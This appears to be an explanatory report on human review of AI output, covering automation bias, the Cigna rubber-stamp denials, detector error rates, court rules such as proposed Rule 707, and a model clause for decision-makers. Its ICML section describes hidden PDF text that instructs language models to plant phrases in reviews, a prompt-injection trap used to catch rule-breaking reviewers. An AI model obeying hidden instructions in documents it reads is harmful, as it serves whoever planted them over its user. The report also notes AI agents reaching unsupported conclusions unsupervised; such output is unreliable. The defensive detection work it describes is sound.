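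*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that divided 288 researchers into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper and look for coding errors. Some teams could use ChatGPT freely, while others had to let it lead and could not read the paper or the code themselves.

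| | Without AI | With AI help | Led by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

In a 2024 experiment, teams with AI help found fewer than half as many major errors in other researchers' work as teams without it. The teams were not checking AI output, but the result matters to any journal that gives its reviewers AI. Today's models would probably find far more errors themselves, so the size of the gap is out of date.

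Human review did seem to help in a newer experiment. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out complete social science projects. When the agents worked unsupervised, 72 of 100 projects had a critical failure, such as a conclusion that the data did not support. In a second version, a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Fixed code also replaced the AI's own code for preparing and analysing the data. With both changes, 16 of 100 projects had a critical failure.

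A smaller follow-up suggested that the approvals and the fixed code each contributed. But Zhu and colleagues did not measure how carefully people reviewed anything, and 35% of the supervised projects still lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect.

Some of the largest effects of automation bias appear in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The setting was artificial, but these drops are very large for people doing their own job.

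Training does not seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about the cases than those who received error-free advice.

Doctors may be more independent in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with those by doctors who did not, and a classification program could barely tell them apart. This is some evidence that the doctors were not copying the AI's assessments, but the notes would also look alike if the AI wrote roughly what a doctor would have written.

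The contrast between the law students and the radiologists fits the idea that people check better when the answer is easy to verify. A student could click on the date of a debtor's last payment and see whether the assistant had read it correctly. A radiologist could look at the image, but no single part of it settled the rating.

### A denial every 1.2 seconds

In the fall of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. In a letter signed by Cheryl Dopke, one of its medical directors, the insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

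Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, according to former employees, a program compared each test with a list of diagnoses the company would pay for. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one doctor said. The program used matching rules, not a language model, so this failure didn't require advanced AI.

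Dopke rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At four minutes each, it would have taken about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work, so nobody could have given those claims real consideration in two months.

Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say that doctors could reject claims without examining them, and told the trade publication Becker's that the system speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. But Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these rejections. He said reviewing each one would have meant hiring many more medical directors. For cheap tests, a proper review could cost more than paying the bill.

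Van Terheyden appealed twice. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a decision.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* uses the Cigna case to show how a reviewer can keep the job title but lose the ability to review decisions as automated ones multiply. Farach et al. (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, saw something similar on a small scale when research teams using several AI tools produced material faster than they could evaluate it together.

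### Blame for the nearest person

If a system like this harms someone, the blame may fall on a person who had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, but this protects the technology and its designers.

One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging that triggered the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks,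 the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish objects that people judged the operators as if they had been in control, when their managers and the control room's designers had largely determined what they could see and do. She does not deny that the operators made mistakes.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and a detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The detective could have investigated more thoroughly, so some of the blame was fair. But the people who introduced such an unreliable system had more power to prevent the arrest.

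The person responsible for a decision need not be the person closest to it. A fair way to assign blame is to ask whether someone had the information to notice the error, enough time to look for it, and the authority to stop the decision. An editor given one minute per story doesn't have enough time, but the manager who set that pace meets all three conditions, at least for the decision to set it.

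### What it costs to catch a rare error

Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one of every 100 outputs. Checking an output takes 10 minutes, and the check catches half the mistakes. The reviewer then catches one mistake for every 200 outputs:

```
time per mistake caught = time per check ÷ (error rate × share caught)
                        = 10 minutes ÷ (0.01 × 0.5)
                        = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours
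```

The table shows what happens at other error rates. In the last row, the reviewer has become less attentive and catches only a tenth of the mistakes.

| Error rate | Share caught | Hours of checking per mistake caught | Mistakes missed in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Half | 3.3 | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | Half | 33 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 333 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | A tenth | 1,667 | 9 |

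Whether 33 hours is too much depends on the harm. It is worth spending that long to stop a court from ordering someone to pay a debt they do not owe, but not to remove a clumsy sentence from a council report. Expert checks can cost much more. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 to reproduce one economics study. If one study in 100 had a serious error and the check caught half of them, each error caught would cost about $73,000.

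Many AI systems still make mistakes far more often than once in 100 outputs. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examined 41,331 AI summaries of news articles and found that the source article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences. The article contradicted or did not confirm the rest, about one in six. An editor who checks summaries like these will regularly find something to fix, so they have a reason to keep checking.

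Editors have less reason to check when mistakes are rarer. If one story in 100 contains a mistake, an editor who checks 40 council stories a night for 10 minutes each would work for nearly seven hours and catch a mistake every two or three nights. All the other checks would seem unnecessary. It would be natural to start skimming, and the editor might never learn about the mistakes they missed.

A supervisor would find it hard to notice that an editor had stopped checking. If 99% of stories are correct before review, approving them all unread leaves 99% correct, while a careful review that catches half the mistakes raises that only to 99.5%.

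The evidence for this effect is indirect. In Dratsch's experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and the radiologists then followed many wrong ones. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. Finding invented citations may have made these students more careful, but careful students are also more likely to find them. None of these studies varied how often the AI was wrong. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 cases, a far higher rate than a good system would produce, so nobody knows how they would have done if one suggestion in 1,000 had been wrong.

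### Better ways to check

When there isn't time to check everything thoroughly, the responsible person can check a random sample thoroughly instead. In the Los Angeles audit, three law students independently read each of 188 cases for an average of 14 minutes, roughly 130 hours in total. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented a judgment but that the court's quick review of every case had missed. A newsroom could likewise check a sample of its summaries to find out whether a supplier's update had made them worse.

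Sampling measures how often a system fails, but it does nothing for a debtor whose case is not in the sample. It therefore suits a newspaper's routine reports better than a court that owes everyone a judge's attention. An institution that reviews everything could plant known errors among the real outputs. Reviewers would then find mistakes more often, and their supervisor could measure what share of the planted errors they catch.

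A reviewer can also form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Green is sceptical of oversight in general, but cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of an algorithm. The optional annex to Quebec's guidelines recommends that judges do something similar. But the person then does the whole job, so the AI saves little time. That is acceptable for a judge or a journal referee, whose role is to exercise their own judgment, but it would make no sense for the 40 council stories.

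A second AI system could also direct the reviewer's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on assessments by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

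The result is promising, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The researchers had also planted the errors, and other models may be good at spotting planted errors but miss the mistakes that all models tend to make.

A minimum time for each case, or a limit on how many cases one person may sign in a day, would address the cause of the Cigna problem more directly. Employers often set a maximum time instead. A later report on Cigna, republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, describes a four-minute target for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. One doctor recalled colleagues complaining that they could not do a good job that quickly.

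A limit on cases is probably better than a minimum time, because a reviewer can meet the minimum by leaving a file open while doing something else. Either way, the records would be more useful for exposing bad reviews than for proving good ones. Nobody can properly review a case in 1.2 seconds, but a file can be open for ten minutes without anyone reading it.

### What a signature is worth when the check is weak

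A signature can be useful even if the signer misses most errors, because it creates a duty that the person harmed can enforce. The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California, where insurers must conduct a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. They could argue that Cigna had failed to review claims without having to show that its matching rules were bad. Their case would have been much harder if the law had let a program reject claims on its own.

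Liability may also make institutions more careful before anything goes wrong. A publisher that has to pay for defamatory AI text has a reason to buy a better model or publish fewer stories, even if its editors are poor at spotting errors. This defence of signatures can hold even when human review works poorly, but only if liability falls on someone who can change the system. Elish's examples show how easily it can fall on the nearest employee instead. A medical director at Cigna could have refused to sign, but the company chose the list, the software and the workload.

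For that reason, the organisation that chooses the system should be liable for its errors, and individual reviewers only for what they had the time and information to examine. Green would also require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, give evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight, and have the public review and approve the plan. Under the same rule, an insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim would have had to show that this was enough time to review it properly.

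## How a limit can be drafted and enforced

Even if the responsible person is willing to check the AI's work, a limit on AI can fail because its wording covers the wrong things or because nobody can prove a breach. The drafter has to decide which task to reserve for humans, what counts as delegating it, what records people must keep, who has to prove what, who may complain, and what happens after a breach.

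### Naming the task

At a hearing in November 2026, a lawyer in an employment case in East St. Louis, Illinois, answered nearly all of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions by reading a chatbot's replies from his phone. On November 30 she banned lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*, 2026).

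The order is easy to follow because it names an activity and a time. It is also unusually easy to enforce, since the judge can see someone reading from a phone.

Rules that start from the technology are harder to write, because a rule that names one product soon misses others. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) looked at US court decisions about lawyers who had relied on AI hallucinations. Only 117 of the decisions identified the tool. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 involved products sold specifically to lawyers.

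A broad definition, by contrast, can cover too much. A proposed US rule of evidence first covered anything "machine-generated", and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that this would literally include a computer printout. The drafters switched to "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, but this arguably still includes a thermostat.

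Reserving a task for a person avoids most of this trouble. If only the editor may decide whether to accept a paper, it doesn't matter whether the editor would otherwise have left the decision to a language model, a scoring formula or an assistant.

### Telling help from delegation

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its 2026 reviewers two sets of rules. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. One aim, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*, was to keep human assessment a crucial part of reviewing. Policy B is much harder to enforce, because a reviewer can ask a model to explain a theorem and then ask it whether the paper should be accepted.

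In the Quebec arbitration case, Justice Sheehan's test was whether someone else had taken control of the reasons, which is hard for an outsider to judge. A drafter can approximate this test by requiring decision-makers to write down a provisional answer and their main reasons before asking any software what the outcome should be. They may then consult a model and change their mind, as they might after talking to a colleague. This rule turns the optional advice in the annex to Quebec's guidelines into a duty and leaves a document that someone else can inspect.

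An editor could also ask an author to explain the paper in a live conversation. This is weak evidence of who did the thinking, because the author might have learned the explanation from a model. But an author who can answer unexpected questions at least understands the paper, which is part of what the limit is meant to ensure.

### Bans, signatures, disclosure and reliability tests

The form of a rule determines what must be proved to enforce it. Enforcing a ban on AI requires proof that someone used it, while a signature rule holds the signer responsible without that proof. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a US state that amended its court rules to require anyone filing a document to verify that the legal authorities in it exist and are accurately cited. If a cited case is invented, the signer has broken the rule, whether a chatbot or a person invented it.

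Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of citation error. A database lookup can find cases that don't exist and names that don't match their reference numbers. To find a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a real case that doesn't support the argument, a person or a machine has to read the opinion.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) combined a signature rule with a disclosure rule for 2026. Authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of a language model and were responsible for its output. ICLR announced that it would reject papers whose authors used models extensively without disclosing that use.

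A reliability test lets people use AI output for a given purpose only if they first show that the system works well enough. The best-developed example is Rule 707, a proposed US rule of evidence that originally applied to "machine-generated" evidence.

| Kind of rule | Example | What someone has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | ICML's Policy A | The reviewer used AI | AI use is easy to hide |
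| Signature | Verification of court filings | The signed work contains an error | Accurate work passes even if nobody thought about it |
| Disclosure | ICLR's policy | The author used AI and did not say so | Dishonest people can ignore it |
| Reliability test | Proposed Rule 707 | The system is reliable (the side relying on it must prove this) | Proof is expensive |

A signature rule is usually the best choice for lawyers' filings, because a sound argument does no harm even if an AI wrote it. The rule is not enough for judges and arbitrators, who owe the parties a decision that is their own as well as accurate.

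### Records

Courts have begun to treat AI prompts as something the other side may see. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Connecticut case in which an expert witness used generative AI to prepare a report. A magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over the expert's prompts because experts have to disclose their methods, and the prompts had affected which documents this expert read. The order is on hold pending an objection.

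The reasoning is persuasive when applied to experts, whose methods are supposed to be open to challenge. It does not apply directly to judges and arbitrators, because the law keeps their deliberations secret. A rule could require them to keep the record but let only a reviewing judge see it.

The record-keeping duty should also be narrow, covering only what the person asked the AI about the question they were supposed to decide. A referee who has to save every request to fix a comma will probably stop keeping records or stop reporting AI use.

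### Rule 707: the standard for experts

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably to the case.

It is unclear whether a program has to pass the same test. Prosecutors might want to tell a jury that facial recognition software matched the defendant to a video. Rule 702 applies if they call an expert who relied on the software, but it may not if they call a technician who only typed in the request and printed the answer. The defence then cannot cross-examine the software, and nobody in the courtroom can explain its conclusion.

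Rule 707 would close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft, written by the committee that Judge Jesse Furman chairs. If AI output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, the side offering it would have to meet the same four requirements. That side would also have to notify the other side in advance, and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that found a low error rate.

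The committee's draft note lists what a judge should consider:

- whether the training data represents the people involved in the case
- whether earlier tests resembled the way the party is now using the system
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether the opponent knows enough about how it works

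If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them. But an expert could persuade the judge to admit them by describing how the developers trained the system and showing that it rarely errs. The draft thus requires a system's authority to be justified for a particular purpose, much as Lange does. It doesn't reserve any new tasks for people. The jury would treat the AI's results as advice, with a person normally vouching for the AI, and would still make the decision.

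### Why the project stalled

The first draft was open for public comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026, according to Proskauer. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026)). Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that lawyers for plaintiffs and defendants sometimes raised similar concerns, and that the Justice Department had already cast the only vote against the proposal in 2025.

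Commenters disagreed on basic points. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought good test results should be enough. A few argued there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

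On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to revise the rule and study it further instead of sending it forward. Any version would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider, among other things, whether the rule was necessary (Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI.

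The committee also has a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), in reserve. The case for waiting is stronger here. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a challenge to evidence as a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), although that figure excludes fakes that nobody noticed. Ontario is going ahead with draft rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November.

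Waiting is harder to justify for Rule 707, because defendants already face unexplained software matches and the existing rules don't clearly require anyone to show that the software works. The dispute over how to define "machine-generated" matters less than it seems, because the rule would apply only to output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it. It would not cover a printed receipt, however broadly a court read the term.

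### Who has to prove what

The draft on deepfakes is more useful for limits on delegation because it divides the burden of proof. To force an inquiry, a party that calls a video fake must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with AI. The side offering the video must then show that it is more likely than not authentic.

The same two steps would suit a complaint that an arbitrator let AI decide a case. In the Quebec case, the untraceable citations would easily have met the first step. The arbitrator would then have had to show that the reasoning was his own, for instance with a dated note from before he used the tool. It is fair to place that burden on him because only he could have kept such evidence. If the first step were dropped, every disappointed party could demand an inquiry without evidence.

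### Why AI use is hard to prove

A team at Stanford tried to measure how many lawsuits people now draft with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many standard paragraphs, which makes AI drafting harder to detect.

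To choose their settings, the researchers compared court filings containing hallucinations, which they knew involved AI, with a set of controls. They then estimated what share of new complaints were more like the hallucinated filings than like those written before ChatGPT. The share rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports the same result for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases.

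A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such an estimate can work. Say a detector flags 60% of filings known to involve AI, 5% of those from before ChatGPT, and 25% of this year's. If *p* is the share of this year's filings that involve AI, then:

```
0.60 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.25
p = 0.20 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 36%
```

The estimate can be good even though the detector is poor, because the calculation corrects for both kinds of error. But the estimate can't be used to identify the filings that make up the 36%. The detector missed 40% of them, and about one in eight of those it flagged had no AI involvement. A court could use the estimate to plan its staffing, but not to decide whom to punish.

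Accusing individuals is even riskier when AI use is rare. The table shows this for 10,000 texts and a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It also includes the error rates from *DoPE* (2026), a system that plants hidden decoys in exam papers to catch students who give the papers to a chatbot. The system detected 91.4% of AI use and wrongly flagged 8.7% of honest work.

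| Detector | Texts written with AI | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 2% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| *DoPE* | 20% | 1,828 | 696 | 28% |
| *DoPE* | 2% | 183 | 853 | 82% |

The detector is equally good in the first two rows, but a larger share of its accusations are false in the second because there are fewer guilty people to find and more innocent ones to accuse by mistake. A ban that works therefore makes the detector's accusations less trustworthy.

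Real detectors can also do much worse on specialised writing. In *SnapJudge* (2026), the detector Pangram 4 recognised only about 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when given only the text of a PDF. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%, and calls detectors "a limited signal, not a verdict". The Stanford researchers expect detection to become harder as developers train models to imitate human writing.

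### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML found a way to avoid most false accusations. It did not use a general AI detector at all, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain. The organisers set a trap in every submitted paper:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the PDF, which a language model would read but a person would not see. It told the model to include both phrases in its review.
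3. They looked for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed to Policy A, the complete ban.
4. A person inspected every flagged review, for example to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction.

There are more than 14 billion possible pairs of phrases, so an honest reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the right two by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at one in 10,000. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would be expected to flag 100 out of 10,000 honest reviews.

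The conference organizers found that 506 people had written 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person reviewing on behalf of each paper had broken the ban.

The true number of violations was probably higher. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but the trap catches only people who upload the PDF and paste the answer, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The rate among reviews by people who had promised not to use AI was also higher than 1%, because that figure is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B.

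Agarwal and colleagues write that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A, so the reviewers had little excuse. Some may still have accepted the ban reluctantly, because under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors who required a review without AI for their own paper had to be willing to review without it too.

The penalty is easier to criticise. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that a reviewer's misconduct could lead to the rejection of all their submissions, regardless of merit. But a rejected paper may have co-authors who reviewed nothing and broke no rule. Barring the reviewer from submitting the following year would harm fewer co-authors, because they could plan for the ban.

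ICML's hidden-text trap may not work for long, because reviewers can strip out the text and developers have good reasons to train models to ignore it. A model that resists the kind of hidden instructions Quebec's guidelines warn judges about would also ignore ICML's phrases.

### Sanctions on lawyers

Courts have punished far more people for invented citations than for any other misuse of AI described here. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has tracked the cases since April 2025. His database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not list every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Some of the listed cases ended in only a warning, not a penalty.

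Vaquill counted the US entries on October 12, when the whole database had 2,184.

| US entries, October 12, 2026 | |
|---|---|
| All entries | 1,492 |
| Involving people without lawyers | 885 |
| Involving lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyer entries marked as a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer entries with a payment of more than $1 | 158 |
| Median payment | $3,000 |
| Largest payment | $110,204 |

The payments include the other side's legal costs as well as fines. Some penalties are more serious. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In November the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of citation errors (So 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

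Courts often give lighter penalties to lawyers who admit what happened. A US appeals court fined one lawyer $2,500 in February and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Another fined two lawyers $2,500 each in June and suspended them for six months, adding that disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalty. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

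It is unclear how much the sanctions deter AI-tainted filings. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that they persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training. New cases in the database have since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly attributes the fall to better AI tools. Fear of punishment may also have contributed, but the figures do not show how much each mattered.

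These rules work as well as they do partly because someone has a reason to look for breaches. The opposing lawyer gains by finding a fake case, and the judge can confirm it in minutes. Scientific publishing has no such opponent, so ICML's organisers had to search for breaches themselves. When a judge has used AI, the losing party has the strongest motive to look but cannot sue the judge, so a right to complain needs another route.

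### What strict rules cost

Strict rules can lead people to hide their AI use. Very few authors disclose it even where journals require them to, and a harsh penalty for admitted use gives them another reason to stay silent. A disclosure rule works only if people who disclose AI use fare better than those caught hiding it. The courts' leniency towards lawyers who admit what they did is a sensible model for journals.

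People without lawyers bear much of the burden. According to The Decoder, they filed about 11% of US federal civil cases for two decades, but 16.8% (41,490 lawsuits) in fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds a similar increase and more complaints worded like AI text, though it treats the wording as a rough indicator, not proof. If AI explains much of the rise, some of these people may be suing only because a chatbot made it possible.

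A ban like Rosenstengel's affects people who represent themselves more than it affects lawyers. A lawyer can answer a judge's question from training, while someone fighting an eviction alone may have only a chatbot on their phone. Detectors could make this worse because, as Georgetown Law points out, they disproportionately flag the work of people who are not native English speakers. But letting these litigants rely on a chatbot without help does not protect them either. They account for 59% of the US entries in Charlotin's database, and they can lose a claim by citing an invented case when they might have won with real ones.

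Courts could look up every citation when a document arrives and return the document for correction if a cited case does not exist. A computer can do this cheaply, and nobody has to find out whether the writer used AI. This check would not catch a real case that the writer has misread, but the other side can point that out.

Strict rules also take time and discourage useful work. After ICML deleted the 795 reviews, some of its organisers had to find replacement reviewers. Bloomberg Law reports that law firms hold back from AI tools their clients want them to use, partly because of negative messages from judges. It also quotes a complaint about the "Babel-like approach" of courts that each write their own rules. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it. That was reasonable, since lawyers were already responsible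 for whatever they signed.

### A model clause

The clause below is for people who have a duty to others to use their own judgment, such as judges, arbitrators and journal editors. It would be too slow for routine news reports, and it does not restrict litigants or authors. A decision-maker could still consult a model first and write the provisional note afterwards, but that would require deliberate deception, and the software's records might expose it.

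| Clause | Problem it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. The decision-maker personally decides the outcome and the main reasons for it. | Definitions of AI are too broad or soon out of date. This wording covers any substitute, human or machine. |
| 2. The decision-maker may use software for other work. Before asking any software about the outcome, they must write and date a provisional decision with reasons. | Help and delegation look the same from outside. The order of events leaves a trace. |
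| 3. They must read the relevant part of every source on which their reasons rely. | Confirming that a case exists does not show that it supports the point. |
| 4. They must keep the note, and any exchange with software about the outcome, for one year. Only the reviewer in part 6 may see them. | Without a record, a complaint comes down to one person's word. Open access would end the secrecy of deliberations. |
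| 5. A complainant must present specific evidence of a breach, and a detector's score alone is not enough. The decision-maker must then show that they probably complied. | Outsiders cannot see how someone reached a decision, but unsupported accusations waste time and detectors accuse innocent people. |
| 6. Anyone directly affected may complain to an independent reviewer within 60 days of finding the evidence, and within one year of the decision. | Signs of a breach may appear after the deadline for an appeal, but disputes also have to end. |
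| 7. After a breach, a different person decides the matter again, unless the breach clearly made no difference. | Cancelling every flawed decision would punish winners who did nothing wrong. |
| 8. A prompt admission reduces any penalty. The institution answers for breaches caused by a workload that left too little time. | Harsh penalties encourage concealment, and blame tends to fall on the nearest employee. |
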